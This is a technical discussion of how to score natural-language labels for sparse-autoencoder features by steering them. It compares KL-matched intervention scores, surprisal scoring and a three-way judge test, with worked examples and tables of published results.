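Features matched on $\sigma$ can still differ in their effects. $\sigma$ is an average over prompts, so a feature that moves one prompt out of three by 1.5 and does not move the others has the same $\sigma$ of 0.5 as a feature that moves all three by 0.5. $\sigma$ also covers only the next token after the prompt, and the effects of two matched features can diverge as the model generates more text.

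### Prompts and length of text

The two main scoring procedures both use KL targets, but differ in almost everything else.

| Setting | Paulo and colleagues | Gur-Arieh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the feature | Adding | Clamping |
| Tokens steered | Last prompt token and all new ones | All |
| Prompts | 30 passages that activate the feature, cut at the first activating token | "I think", "We" and "The explanation is simple:" |
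| New tokens | Up to 8 | Up to 25 |
| Strength | Several KL targets, each within 10 percent | KL 0.25 and 0.5, upwards and downwards |
| Steered texts per feature | 30 at each target | 12 |

Paulo and colleagues rank 64-token passages by the feature's strongest activation in each, then draw evenly from five bands of that ranking. Cutting a passage at the first activating token makes the model start writing where the feature naturally activates. This suits features that act only in particular contexts. For example, a feature that closes brackets has little effect after "I think", but its effect can show after a passage of code. But the strongest activation may come long after the cut, so some prompts, even from the top band, end where the feature is barely active.

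The method excludes features that activate on fewer than 200 of the 10 million sampled tokens, because there aren't enough passages to test them on. In an SAE with 131,000 features per layer for Gemma-2 9B, about 30 percent of features don't activate more than 200 times on that sample, and 15 percent never activate. On text closer to the SAE's training data, the share below 200 fell to 15 percent, so the choice of corpus affects which labels get a score.

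A passage that activates a feature is probably already about the feature's topic, so the control has to be an unsteered continuation of the same passage, as in the intervention score.

Open-ended prompts avoid this problem and work for any feature, including one that never activates on the corpus. But they can miss the effect of a feature that depends on context, and matching the KL makes this harder to notice. If a feature has hardly any effect after "I think", the tester still raises the clamp until the KL reaches 0.25. The generated text then shows the effect of an extreme clamp in an unusual context, which may have little to do with the feature's usual role. The calibration also uses only three next-token distributions per setting, one for each prompt.

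Whether a steering effect shows up depends on the length of the text as well as the strength. In the simplified case above, the chance that the promoted token doesn't appear in $n$ new tokens is $(1-q)^n = e^{-\sigma n}$. At a KL of 0.25, that is 14 percent for 8 tokens and 0.2 percent for 25. With many prompts, 8 tokens may be enough to catch a favoured word, but they are too few to show a change in style or the way a character speaks. Even 25 tokens is only a sentence or so.

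Gur-Arieh and colleagues also steer downwards, and half of their texts come from this. In their sample for a feature labelled as "urgent global issues such as epidemics and invasions", the upward texts are full of the theme, including an invasion of worms in a barn. The downward texts discuss films, software and job offers, with no visible link to the label, so for features like this one they don't help the judge. Downward steering does help with features that have a clear effect when turned down, like some of those Danilov and colleagues labelled.

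### How far the prompt changes the effect

Duan measured how much the effect of steering varies from one context to another. For 300 features in each of four models, Duan added the feature's direction, with a coefficient of 1, at the last token of 48-token contexts. Some contexts activated the feature strongly, some were random, and some activated it weakly or not at all. Steering in each context produces a vector of changes in the token scores. Stability is the average absolute cosine between these vectors and their mean. It is 1 if steering changes the scores along the same line in every context and near 0 if its effect is different in each one.

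Duan then tried to predict this stability before any steering, from properties such as how close a feature's direction is to others in the SAE, which features tend to be active with it, and which tokens its direction promotes. The stability measure here also accounted for the sign of the effect. On features the predictor had not seen, the rank correlation between predicted and measured stability was 0.55 for GPT-2 small, 0.59 for Pythia-70M, 0.40 for Gemma-2 2B and 0.45 for Llama-3.1 8B. A second outcome was side effects, measured as the number of features in a later layer that changed noticeably, relative to the size of the effect on the output.

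As a practical check, Duan compared the features with the best and worst predictions on new contexts.

| Model | Stability, best group | Stability, worst group | Side effects, best group | Side effects, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

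The prediction clearly helped with stability in the two small models and with side effects in Llama. The evidence for side effects in GPT-2 is weaker, because the difference is not significant under the strictest correction for multiple tests. In Gemma, the stability difference was in the opposite direction but not significant, and the gain on side effects was small.

For output tests, the level of stability matters more than the gap between groups. In the two larger models, stability is around 0.2 in both groups, so a feature's effect in one context is a poor guide to its effect in another. If that holds at the strengths used in scoring, a test with three prompts samples very little of a feature's behaviour. It may not hold, because Duan steered much more weakly. The KL was about 0.007 in Pythia and rounded to zero in GPT-2, while the scoring procedures target 0.25 or more. With such weak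 steering, numerical noise may account for some of the disagreement between contexts. In GPT-2, the best group was still more stable when Duan halved or doubled the coefficient, but doubling it still leaves the KL far below 0.25.

It is better to use such predictions to give features with low predicted stability more prompts than to drop those features from a test. Dropping them would raise the average score without improving any label.

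### Text that breaks down

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also checked their choice of targets by repeating the output test on 800 features of Gemma-2 2B with KL targets of 0.5 and 1 instead of 0.25 and 0.5. The scores were similar, but the text was more repetitive or nonsensical. For a feature with a label about buying, viewing and downloading products, steering upwards at a KL of 1 made the model continue "I think" with a string of Spanish and English words for buying and renting. Steering downwards at the same strength produced a row of zeros and ones. They kept the lower targets because the outputs at the higher ones no longer reflected the model's probable behaviour.

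The similar scores suggest that the exact choice of target matters little, though the two runs shared the 0.5 setting and so are not fully independent. They are weaker evidence that the score itself is sound, because the judge is told to consider the content of the texts and ignore their quality. A text that just repeats "purchase" therefore matches a label about purchasing, and the score cannot distinguish a feature that makes the model write sensibly about shopping from one that makes it repeat a word.

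Khan and colleagues filter out broken text by discarding a reply if it has fewer than five tokens, if one token appears more than 15 times in a row, or if the unsteered model gives its tokens an average log-probability below −5, which corresponds to a typical probability under 0.7 percent. At layer 20 this removed about 24 percent of the data. The thresholds don't carry over directly to an output test. For instance, an 8-token text can't contain a run of more than 15 tokens, so a tester would have to scale that rule to the text's length. It also seems better to report the share of broken texts for each feature than to discard them silently, because if most of a feature's texts are broken at the target strength, the test hasn't really examined its label.

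### Features that do not respond

Khan and colleagues measured how much steering a feature needs to produce a fixed change in behaviour. They chose features that were more active on safety-related prompts than on neutral text and that had at least a small effect on the model's predictions. They steered each feature upwards on 100 prompts from a safety benchmark, with coefficients from 0.25 to 20, and recorded the smallest coefficient that raised the refusal rate by ten percentage points. For some features, none of the tested coefficients raised it that much.

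| Model and layer | Features tested | No response within the range |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, layer 20 | 100 | 12% |
| Gemma-2 2B, layer 22 | 100 | 27% |
| Gemma-2 9B, layer 20 | 75 | 2.7% |
| Gemma-2 9B, layer 36 | 100 | 46% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, layers 15 and 23 | 300 each | 0% |

The share depends heavily on the threshold. With a wider SAE at layer 20 of Gemma-2 2B, it was 3 percent when the threshold was a rise of 5 points and 30 percent when it was a rise of 20.

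A feature in the last column isn't necessarily inert. Khan and colleagues took the layer 36 features that missed the threshold, steered them downwards at a coefficient of 20, and found that refusals fell substantially. They conclude that these features do respond but need stronger steering than the grid allowed. That is plausible, but broken text would also lower the refusal rate. Their classifier looks for phrases such as "I cannot", which broken text doesn't contain, and its agreement with an independent judge fell to 50 percent at that coefficient. Some features may also have missed the upward threshold because the text broke down before refusals became common.

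They also tested whether the geometry of the SAE predicts the coefficient each feature needs. If two features have directions with cosine similarity $c$, adding $\alpha$ times the first also moves the vector along the second by about $\alpha c$. At layer 20 of Gemma-2 9B, the average similarity between a feature and its 50 nearest neighbours was 0.21, so adding 10 units of one feature adds about 2 units of each neighbour. Features in crowded regions needed smaller coefficients, with a rank correlation of −0.55 at that layer. The correlation was about −0.2 in Llama, and in Qwen3-8B the features that failed to respond tended to be in crowded regions. Geometry explained almost none of the variation in coefficient size, so it can't replace searching for the right strength.

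Features that were easy to steer had neighbours about 3.4 times more aligned with refusal than the neighbours of features that were hard to steer. When a test of a label attributes refusals to an easily steered feature, the feature's neighbours may therefore be partly responsible.

If a test uses fixed coefficients, steering a feature that doesn't respond produces text much like unsteered text. The intervention score is then close to zero, and in the three-way choice test the judge has to guess, with a one-in-three chance of being right. Either result looks like a wrong label. Suppose the judge picks the right text for 80 percent of the features that respond and for a third of those that don't. A layer where 2.7 percent fail to respond would score 79 percent, and a layer where 46 percent fail would score 59 percent, even if the labels were equally good.

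Matching the KL removes most of this problem, because the search keeps raising the coefficient until the model's predictions change. But the predictions can change without the labelled behaviour appearing, and if a feature needs a very large coefficient, the text may reflect the strength of the steering more than the feature itself. A tester should therefore record the coefficient as a multiple of the feature's highest natural activation. Features that miss the KL target, or reach it only with broken text, should be counted separately as untested labels. Averaging them in as failures would make the labels look worse than the evidence warrants, and omitting them without saying so would overstate how complete the test was.

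## Scoring by how much steered text points to the label

To test a feature's label, a tester steers the feature at a set strength and compares the steered text with clean text. Paulo and colleagues' intervention score measures how much more probable the label becomes for a judge who has read the steered text rather than the clean text. They first posted the score in October 2024 and published it at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2025.

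### The formula

$$S = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{i\sim\mathcal{G}_I(x)}\big[\log p_M(z\mid i)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{g\sim\mathcal{G}(x)}\big[\log p_M(z\mid g)\big]\Big]$$

- $z$ is the label and $x$ is a prompt.
- $\mathcal{G}(x)$ is the distribution of texts that the subject model writes after $x$ without steering, and $g$ is one such text. The model samples at temperature 1, meaning that it draws each token from its own unmodified probabilities.
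- $\mathcal{G}_I(x)$ is the same distribution with the intervention $I$ applied while the model writes, and $i$ is one steered text.
- $p_M(z\mid i)$ is the probability that the judge $M$ gives to the label after reading $i$.

The judge reads the text and then a sentence that breaks off where the label belongs. It predicts the label token by token, giving each token a probability based on everything before it. The logarithms of these probabilities add up to $\log p_M(z\mid i)$. The negative of that sum is the judge's surprisal about the label, so $S$ is the average drop in surprisal when the judge reads steered text instead of clean text.

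The score uses the probability of the label given the text, rather than the probability of the text given the label, because the label is the same string in both terms of the formula. Anything that makes the label improbable in itself, such as a rare word, therefore largely cancels. The probability of a text depends on its length, its topic and how odd it is, and steered text is often odd. Subtracting the probability of the clean text would not remove these influences, because the clean text is a different string.

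Bayes' rule connects the two approaches. For a judge whose probabilities are consistent with one another,

$$\log\frac{p(z\mid i)}{p(z)} = \log\frac{p(i\mid z)}{p(i)}$$

The left side is how much the text raises the probability of the label, and the right side is how much the label raises the probability of the text. Scoring the label therefore gives the same information without requiring an estimate of $p(i)$, the probability of the text in general. Language models only roughly satisfy this identity, because their probabilities also depend on how the prompt is laid out.

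### The procedure

Paulo and colleagues estimate the score as follows.

1. Draw 40 activating passages for the feature in the way described in the previous section. Keep 30 for scoring and give 10 to the explainer.
2. Have the explainer (Llama-3.1 8B) write a short label from the tokens that steering promotes after each of its 10 prompts.
3. Find the coefficient that gives the target KL on the 30 scoring prompts.
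4. For each scoring prompt, let the subject model write one clean and one steered continuation of up to 8 tokens.
5. Have the judge (Llama-3.1 8B base) compute the label's log-probability after each of the 60 texts.
6. Subtract the clean value from the steered value for each prompt, and average the 30 differences.

The explainer and the judge work on different prompts, so the label has to describe an effect that carries over from one set to the other. But both sets come from contexts where the feature is naturally active, so a high score is only weak evidence about the feature's effect in other contexts.

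The judge's prompt consists of worked examples, each with a passage and the sentence "The above passage contains an amplified amount of" followed by a label in quotation marks. For instance, the passage "My favorite food is oranges" has the label "fruits and vegetables", and a passage about a woman's work on information theory has the label "she/her pronouns". The passage under test then appears in the same format with the label left blank, and the judge computes the probability of the feature's label in that position.

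One of the example passages is "Given 4x is less than 10, 4", and the explainer's prompt contains the same sentence without the final 4, so the judge seems to read the prompt together with the new tokens. If the prompt already suggests the label, the label is fairly probable even after the clean text, and steering has less room to raise its probability. Suppose two features are both active on business news, and one promotes more business talk while the other promotes talk about war. The second will probably score higher, even if both labels are equally accurate.

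Paulo and colleagues say they used a base model "for improved calibration". A base model has only learned to continue text, whereas a chat model has had further training to follow instructions and give good answers. That training can concentrate probability on a few phrasings, which makes the probabilities a worse guide to how well a label fits. This matters because the score uses the probability itself, not just the judge's best answer. Suppose an overconfident judge gives the label a probability of 0.5 after one steered text and one in a million after the clean text. The log probabilities differ by 13.1 nats, so the feature scores 0.44 even if the other 29 prompts show no change. A base model doesn't reliably follow instructions, though, so the prompt has to show the format through examples.

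The procedure takes little compute per feature. At each strength, the subject model writes at most 480 new tokens and the judge reads 60 short passages. A tester can reuse the clean texts at every strength. EleutherAI's library for this work, Delphi, has changed since publication. Its project page, *Automated Interpretability*, directs readers who want to reproduce the experiments to an older branch called "article_version".

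### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a feature has the label "bad weather" and a tester scores the label on three prompts.

| Prompt | Label's log-probability after clean text | After steered text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −11.0 | −8.1 | 2.9 |
| 2 | −10.6 | −9.9 | 0.7 |
| 3 | −11.4 | −7.4 | 4.0 |
| Average | −11.0 | −8.47 | 2.53 |

The score is 2.53 nats, which means the steered text makes the label $e^{2.53} \approx 12.6$ times more likely. This is the geometric mean of the factors for the three prompts, which are 18, 2 and 55. Their ordinary average would be 25. Averaging logarithms reduces the influence of a single prompt with a very large factor.

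Even given the steered text, the judge assigns the label a probability of only about 1 in 4,800. This is not a defect, because the judge has to spread its probability over the many phrases that could fill the blank.

The three differences have a standard deviation of about 1.7, so the standard error of the score is about 1.0. With 30 prompts and the same spread, the standard error would be about 0.3, and a gap of 0.2 between two features could still easily be due to chance. Two labels for the same feature are easier to compare because the judge can score both on the same texts, which cancels much of the variation between texts.

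### Random features and shuffled labels

A positive score alone may be weak evidence for a label. A flexible explainer could produce a plausible label for any direction, and a vague label could fit any text that steering has disturbed. Paulo and colleagues ran a control for each possibility.

For the first, they built an untrained SAE. Its encoder and decoder use the same 131,072 random unit-length directions, and only the 50 most active features count as active on any token, close to the trained SAE's average of 51 at layer 32. This limit is needed because the procedure selects passages by activation, and without it a random direction would be active on a large share of text. The random features then go through the same process as the trained ones, from finding passages to writing labels and matching the KL. Because the KL is matched, they change the model's predictions as much as trained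 features do, and any difference in score comes from how well a label can describe the change.

The second control keeps the trained features and their steered texts but shuffles the labels among features of the same layer at the same KL target. This shows what score a label gets when it belongs to a different feature.

The main results are for Gemma 2 9B at layer 32. Trained features scored higher than random directions, and the explainer's labels scored higher than shuffled labels. So the steering effects of trained features are easier to put into words than those of random directions, and the labels contain information about the particular feature.

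In the study of personas by Danilov and colleagues, many random directions passed a filter for consistent effects, which seems to conflict with the comparison with random features. But their judge could describe a change at any length. Most vague effects would fail the intervention score's test, because it requires a short label, written from other prompts, to become more probable after a few new tokens.

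A wrong label can easily score below zero, because evidence for one label counts against the rest. Suppose a judge considers ten labels and gives each a probability of 0.1 after reading clean text. After reading the steered text, it gives the right label 0.55 and each of the others 0.05. The right label scores $\ln 5.5$, or 1.70, and each wrong label scores $\ln 0.5$, or −0.69. A label that scores zero may therefore be better than a typical wrong one without being good. A vague label could score above zero if almost any disturbance to the text makes it seem more likely. The baseline therefore has to come from the scores of shuffled labels at the same layer and strength.

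### Results by strength and layer

The gap between trained and random features at layer 32 was wider when the steering was stronger. An idealised judge makes the dependence on strength more precise. Suppose it knows exactly how the steered model writes for each label, and that it expects ordinary clean text when it has no label. By the identity above, the score then becomes the sum of two KL divergences, averaged over prompts:

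$$S_{\text{ideal}} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{KL}\big(\mathcal{G}_I(x)\,\|\,\mathcal{G}(x)\big) + D_{KL}\big(\mathcal{G}(x)\,\|\,\mathcal{G}_I(x)\big)\Big]$$

These divergences are for whole texts. If steering had the same effect at each of 8 tokens, the second divergence would be $8\sigma$, which is 2 nats at a KL of 0.25 and 4 nats at 0.5. So a perfect label would score lower at the lower strength. Real judges know far less than the one assumed here, but the pattern should be similar.

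*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) argues that the standard check, steering the labelled feature alone at one typical strength, is too narrow because results with other coefficients, groups of features or random directions can change the label. The experiments used small chat models that answered open-ended questions about themselves. Steering with a single feature, a group of nearly orthogonal features or random directions changed the length and angle of the model's vector equally, but produced three different kinds of output. The three conditions did not necessarily have equal KL, so part of the contrast may be a difference in strength. The advice to test more conditions is still sound, and Paulo and colleagues largely follow it by using several KL targets and running random features alongside the trained ones.

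Paulo and colleagues also averaged the scores at each layer of Gemma 2 9B for a few KL values. Scores were small in the early layers and higher in the later ones, while random features had uninterpretable effects even late in the model. They think scores likely rise because later layers are closer to the output. A late feature acts almost directly on the token scores, so it tends to make a particular set of words more likely, and the explainer's evidence shows that kind of effect best.

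With KL matching, early features change next-token probabilities as much as late ones do, so a weak effect on the next token can't explain their low scores. More likely, their effects vary between contexts or take more than 8 tokens to appear, or the explainer can't infer them from a list of promoted tokens. Poor SAE quality is a less likely cause, because scores in the same paper's input tests are lower in the first layers but level after that.

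Layer 32 is about three quarters of the way through Gemma 2 9B's 42 layers, so the main comparison uses a part of the model that suits this test. Scores at layer 5 are likely to be much lower and should be compared with controls from the same layer. A low score at layer 5 doesn't show that the label is wrong, since there may be no short label that fits the effect.

### Why 2.5 nats is not a grade

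Input tests have a fixed scale. With fuzzing, guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect label scores 1. Paulo and colleagues report a median of 0.76 for the 131,000-feature SAEs of Gemma 2 9B, 0.55 for a random SAE and 0.51 for random labels. A reader can tell from the 0.76 alone that the labels are useful but far from perfect.

The intervention score has no such scale, because its maximum depends on the label. A log-probability can't exceed zero, so a label's highest possible score is its average surprisal after clean text. That is 11.0 nats in the worked example and might be 6 for a common one-word label. So a score of 2.53 means little unless the tester also reports the controls for the same layer, strength and judge.

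The choice of judge also affects scores. When Paulo and colleagues kept the labels but replaced the 70-billion-parameter judge in their input tests with an 8-billion-parameter one, the median fuzzing score fell from 0.76 to 0.69. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), a study of input scores, attributes most of their variance to choices in the pipeline. Intervention scores probably depend on the judge at least as much, because they use its probabilities directly.

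The length of the label also affects the score. The difference for one prompt is a sum over the label's tokens $z_1, z_2, \dots$:

$$\log\frac{p(z\mid i)}{p(z\mid g)} = \sum_k \log\frac{p(z_k\mid z_{<k}, i)}{p(z_k\mid z_{<k}, g)}$$

where $z_{<k}$ stands for the tokens before $z_k$. A token adds to the score only if the steered text makes it more likely than the clean text does, given the words before it. In "words related to storms", the first three words add almost nothing. But in "storms, floods and hail", each noun can add a little, so a long accurate label can beat a short accurate one without being more helpful to a reader. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't account for length. They believe that shorter labels are generally more useful and plan to include length in future metrics. Dividing by the number of tokens would be a crude fix, because it would penalise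 labels that need several tokens to express one idea.

The score also depends on how the label is phrased. The sentence in the judge's prompt needs a noun phrase that names something there can be more of, and the explainer writes labels of that kind. Labels from another pipeline may not fit. "Comments on the story instead of telling it" describes a real kind of steering effect, but it reads badly after "an amplified amount of", and the judge may find it equally improbable after either text. A label for what a feature suppresses doesn't fit at all, so testing downward steering would require a different sentence and new examples.

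The tester can remove much of this dependence on wording by scoring the same label on texts steered by other features at the same KL and subtracting that result. This works because a peculiar wording affects both scores similarly. The shuffled control already provides the texts, so the only extra computation is running the judge.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) does not use the written label, because natural-language labels introduce errors of both precision and recall. Its output score measures whether steering promotes the tokens that vocabulary projection lists for a feature. The model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience," with the feature strongly amplified. The score is the probability $p$ of the best-ranked listed token, multiplied by $1 - r/|V|$, where $r$ is the token's rank and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The score lies between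 0 and 1, takes one forward pass to compute and needs no judge. However, it does not test the text labels themselves.

### Surprisal scoring

Paulo and colleagues introduced another score that uses a language model's likelihoods, called surprisal scoring, and the names and formulas invite confusion. In surprisal scoring, the judge reads a passage $x$ from a corpus and computes

$$\log p_M(x\mid z) - \log p_M(x\mid \tilde z)$$

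where $\tilde z$ is a fixed dummy label, "Various unrelated sentences". This is how much the real label helps the judge predict the passage. A good label should help more on passages that activate the feature than on passages that don't. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen activating passage gets a higher value than a randomly chosen non-activating one.

| | Intervention score | Surprisal score |
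|---|---|---|
| Text | Written by the subject model, steered and clean | Corpus passages, activating and non-activating |
| Judge computes the likelihood of | The label, given the text | The text, given the label |
| Baseline | The same label after clean text | A dummy label before the same text |
| Result | Average difference in nats, without a fixed scale | 0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect label |
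| Steering | Yes | No |

The two even use different judges. For surprisal, Paulo and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B base, a much larger model.

In their survey, Feldhus and Kopf list both scores under output-based evaluation and call surprisal scoring "a proxy for causal impact", saying that it measures whether the label reduces the model's loss on relevant inputs. But that loss is the judge's, and the subject model only determines which passages activate the feature. Surprisal scoring doesn't involve changing the feature or looking at what the subject model writes, so a feature whose value no later layer used could still get a perfect score.

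Paulo and colleagues group surprisal with the context-based tests. In their comparison of 800 features, surprisal scores had a rank correlation of 0.79 with embedding scores, which measure how similar a label is to activating passages, and 0.62 with detection scores. Embedding scoring and detection are both input tests, so testers should report surprisal alongside detection and fuzzing, and it can't replace a missing output test.

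The surprisal score has one property worth borrowing, a fixed scale. From the judge's 30 steered and 30 clean log-probabilities for a label, a tester can compute how often a random steered value exceeds a random clean one. In the invented example every steered value is higher than every clean value, so the result is 1. This measure ignores the size of the effect and still depends on the steering strength, but it gives a bounded number to report alongside the score in nats, and one extreme probability from the judge barely changes it.

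## Scoring by picking the steered text out of three sets

The intervention score has no fixed maximum, so a reader can't interpret it without its controls. Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who published their test in July 2025 at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, instead give the judge a label and three sets of steered text and ask which set came from steering the labelled feature. For any label, guessing scores about 33 percent on average and the maximum is 100 percent.

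### The procedure for one feature

1. Pick two other features at random. Their texts will be the decoys.
2. With the three prompts and four KL-matched clamp values set out earlier, let the subject model write 12 texts for each of the three features, or 36 in all.
3. Give the judge, GPT-4o mini, the label and the three sets.
4. The label passes if the judge names the right set.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues chose a small model as the judge to save money, because 36 texts make a long prompt. A comparison with human annotators supports using a model for this. Each feature in a batch needs only 12 texts of its own, because one feature's texts can serve as decoys for another.

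In the prompt, they tell the judge that it will see a hypothesised explanation of a neuron and three sets of completions, and that it should find the set most likely to come from amplifying that neuron. Their further instructions are:

- Look for the literal words of the explanation, or its ideas and themes, appearing more often or with more emphasis.
- Expect noisy text that may contain only keywords from the explanation.
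- Judge the content of the texts and not their quality.
- Avoid elaborate or far-fetched connections.
- Write a brief reason on the first line and only the number of the set on the second. One of the three must be chosen.

The judge has to pick one of the three sets, so it still scores about one in three on average when none of them fits the label. This is true of any judge as long as the tester shuffles the sets. If the right set always came first, a judge that tends to answer "1" when unsure would score well above a third without reading the sets.

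The instruction to look for literal words probably favours labels written from a feature's promoted tokens, since these are likely to contain the words that steering produces. A label written from activating text describes the trigger and may share no words with the steered text, even if the two are related. The prompt also mentions only amplification, although half of the texts come from steering downwards. A judge who follows it literally will look for the label's theme in six texts where it may well be absent.

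### Why the decoys are steered too

All three sets come from steered features, so the judge can't pick the right one by its strangeness and has to rely on what the texts are about. If the judge instead chose between steered and unsteered text, it could pick the stranger set and be right without using the label, because steering often makes text repetitive or strange. A label such as "unusual phrasing" would then score well for nearly every feature.

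Steered decoys also make the test fairer. Unsteered continuations of "I think" have little in common with one another, so any theme in the steered set would stand out. When the decoys are steered with two other features, each set may have a theme, so the label has to specify the right one.

Randomly chosen decoys rarely test how precise a label is. If one feature in a hundred is about sport, the chance that at least one of two decoys is about sport is about 2 percent. The labels "sports" and "basketball free throws" will therefore pass about equally often for a basketball feature, and the test can't show which is more accurate. A tester who needs precise labels could draw the decoys from features whose directions are close to the labelled feature's direction. The scores would fall and would no longer be comparable with published figures, but a pass would be stronger evidence that the label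 is precise.

### What a percentage means

The simplest way to correct for guessing is to assume that the judge either recognises the right set or picks one blindly. If it recognises the set for a share $k$ of features, its accuracy is

$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{3}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \frac{3a-1}{2}$$

On the residual-stream SAE features of Gemma-2 2B, labels from activating text score 49.2 percent and labels from vocabulary projection score 56.5 percent. The formula gives $k = 0.24$ for the activating-text labels and $k = 0.35$ for the projection labels. The judge therefore recognised the steered text from activating-text labels, the usual kind, in about a quarter of cases.

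The correction also shows that a single pass is weak evidence for a label. About 62 percent ($0.35/0.565$) of the projection labels that passed did so because the judge recognised the text, and the rest passed because it guessed correctly. Repeating the test with fresh texts and decoys would help, since a guessing judge gets three trials in a row right only one time in 27.

A judge might have partial knowledge, ruling out one set that is clearly about something else and then guessing between the other two. If it did this for every feature, it would score 50 percent without ever recognising the steered set, which is slightly more than the activating-text labels scored. So $k$ is better read as a rescaled accuracy, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, than as the share of labels that are right.

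Sampling error matters too, because each feature contributes only a pass or a fail. For accuracy $a$ on $n$ features, the 95 percent interval is roughly

$$a \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled 40 features per layer from each SAE. With 40 features and an accuracy near one half, the uncertainty is about 15 points either way. Pooling over 26 layers and two SAE sizes gives 2,080 residual features and reduces the uncertainty to the 2.2 points they report. Correcting for guessing raises it to 3.3 points.

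The 7.3-point gap between the two kinds of label is therefore detectable in the pooled data but would not be at a single layer. A tester who treated the two scores as independent would need about 360 features per label source to detect a gap of that size. Because the same features get both kinds of label, a paired analysis, which looks only at features where one label passes and the other fails, could need fewer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that the test is fairly noisy and suggest reducing the noise in future work.

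### Which labels pass

The labels came from activating text, projection and TokenChange, and from two combinations of all three. Ensemble Raw pools the evidence, and Ensemble Concat joins the labels. The subject models were Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B, its chat-tuned version Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, and GPT-2 small. The table gives the share of labels that passed the three-way test. The 95 percent intervals extend 1.9 to 2.9 percentage points either side of each score.

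| Features | Activating text | Projection | TokenChange | Ensemble Raw | Ensemble Concat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, residual SAEs | 49.2 | 56.5 | 54.9 | 64.9 | 66.9 |
| Gemma-2 2B, MLP SAEs | 35.1 | 37.2 | 40.3 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, residual SAEs | 71.8 | 64.2 | 72.0 | 71.2 | 75.4 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, MLP SAEs | 49.6 | 48.2 | 53.1 | 51.6 | 55.5 |
| Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, MLP neurons | 36.9 | 45.8 | 43.8 | 41.8 | 44.6 |
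| GPT-2 small, residual SAEs | 44.1 | 42.8 | 43.4 | 47.2 | 46.9 |
| GPT-2 small, MLP SAEs | 34.0 | 38.3 | 36.5 | 37.1 | 37.2 |

In Gur-Arieh and colleagues' figures, labels from outputs beat labels from activating text on this test for only some models and feature types, although they summarise their main results as a win "across all models and feature types". Projection wins clearly on Gemma's residual features and the Llama neurons, and narrowly on GPT-2's MLP features. Its lead on Gemma's MLP features is within the noise. It is slightly behind on Llama's MLP features and GPT-2's residual features, and it loses by 7.6 points on Llama's residual features, about as much as it wins by on Gemma's residual features.

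TokenChange does better than projection. It is clearly ahead of activating text in three rows and never clearly behind, which is consistent with its running the layers that projection skips. It is probably the better choice for someone who wants a single output label that takes little compute to produce, at least when there are few enough features that the extra passes are practical.

The scores for MLP features are much lower than for residual features. On Gemma's MLP features, activating-text labels, the usual kind, score 35.1 percent, plus or minus 2.1 points, a range that includes the one-third expected from guessing. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that MLP layers change the residual stream only gradually, which may make their features harder to steer. But matching the KL already compensates for that, so a more likely explanation is that the resulting change has no theme that a short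 label could name, or that a very strong clamp no longer resembles the feature's ordinary effect.

### Why joined labels do well

Ensemble Concat scores 10.4 points higher than the best single method on Gemma's residual features, 9.6 points higher on Gemma's MLP features, and 3.4 points higher on Llama's residual features. On the Llama neurons, it scores 44.6, while projection alone scores 45.8.

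The joined label gives the judge three chances to find a match. Separately, the three kinds of label have recognition rates of 24, 35 and 32 percent. If they succeeded independently across Gemma's residual features, the judge would recognise at least one in 66 percent of cases, and guessing in the rest would bring its accuracy to 78 percent. The observed accuracy of 66.9 percent corresponds to a recognition rate of 50 percent, well above the best single label's 35 percent but well below the 66 percent expected under independence. So the three labels often succeed on the same features, but each adds some that the others miss.

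Gur-Arieh and colleagues instead think joined labels do well because a judge can match a concise description to steered text more easily than a long and detailed one. That explanation seems odd, because three labels joined end to end are hardly concise. The design of the test may be enough to explain the gain. When the decoys are random, an irrelevant clause does little harm because it will rarely describe either of them, while a relevant clause can lead the judge to the right set. The three-way test is therefore biased towards long labels, much as the intervention score is.

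### The same labels on the input test

Here are the results for the same labels on the paper's input test, in which a model writes sentences that should and shouldn't activate the feature.

| Features | Activating text | Projection | TokenChange | Ensemble Raw | Ensemble Concat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, residual SAEs | 56.6 | 50.1 | 44.7 | 66.6 | 57.7 |
| Gemma-2 2B, MLP SAEs | 50.4 | 20.9 | 22.3 | 55.7 | 31.6 |
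| Llama-3.1 8B, residual SAEs | 30.3 | 18.2 | 21.4 | 36.0 | 28.5 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, MLP SAEs | 56.4 | 20.2 | 25.4 | 62.7 | 39.1 |
| Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, MLP neurons | 85.6 | 71.2 | 74.0 | 86.2 | 84.9 |
| GPT-2 small, residual SAEs | 44.4 | 23.7 | 25.4 | 60.4 | 42.4 |
| GPT-2 small, MLP SAEs | 39.7 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 50.2 | 24.4 |

Here the claim about all models and feature types holds. Activating-text labels score higher than both output methods in every row, usually by a wide margin. Ensemble Raw scores higher still in every row, though barely for the neurons, while Ensemble Concat scores lower than activating-text labels in most rows. Ensemble Concat's joined labels also describe the feature's effects, and sentences written from that part of the label may not activate the feature.

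The percentages in different rows aren't directly comparable. A neuron has some activation value on almost any text, so a worthless label would pass about half the time by luck. An SAE feature is inactive on most text, so with a worthless label both sets of sentences would usually have an activation of zero, and the label would fail because the first set isn't higher. The chance of passing by luck is therefore near zero for SAE features, and the neurons' lead, 85.6 percent against 56.6 percent for Gemma's residual features, is less impressive than it looks.

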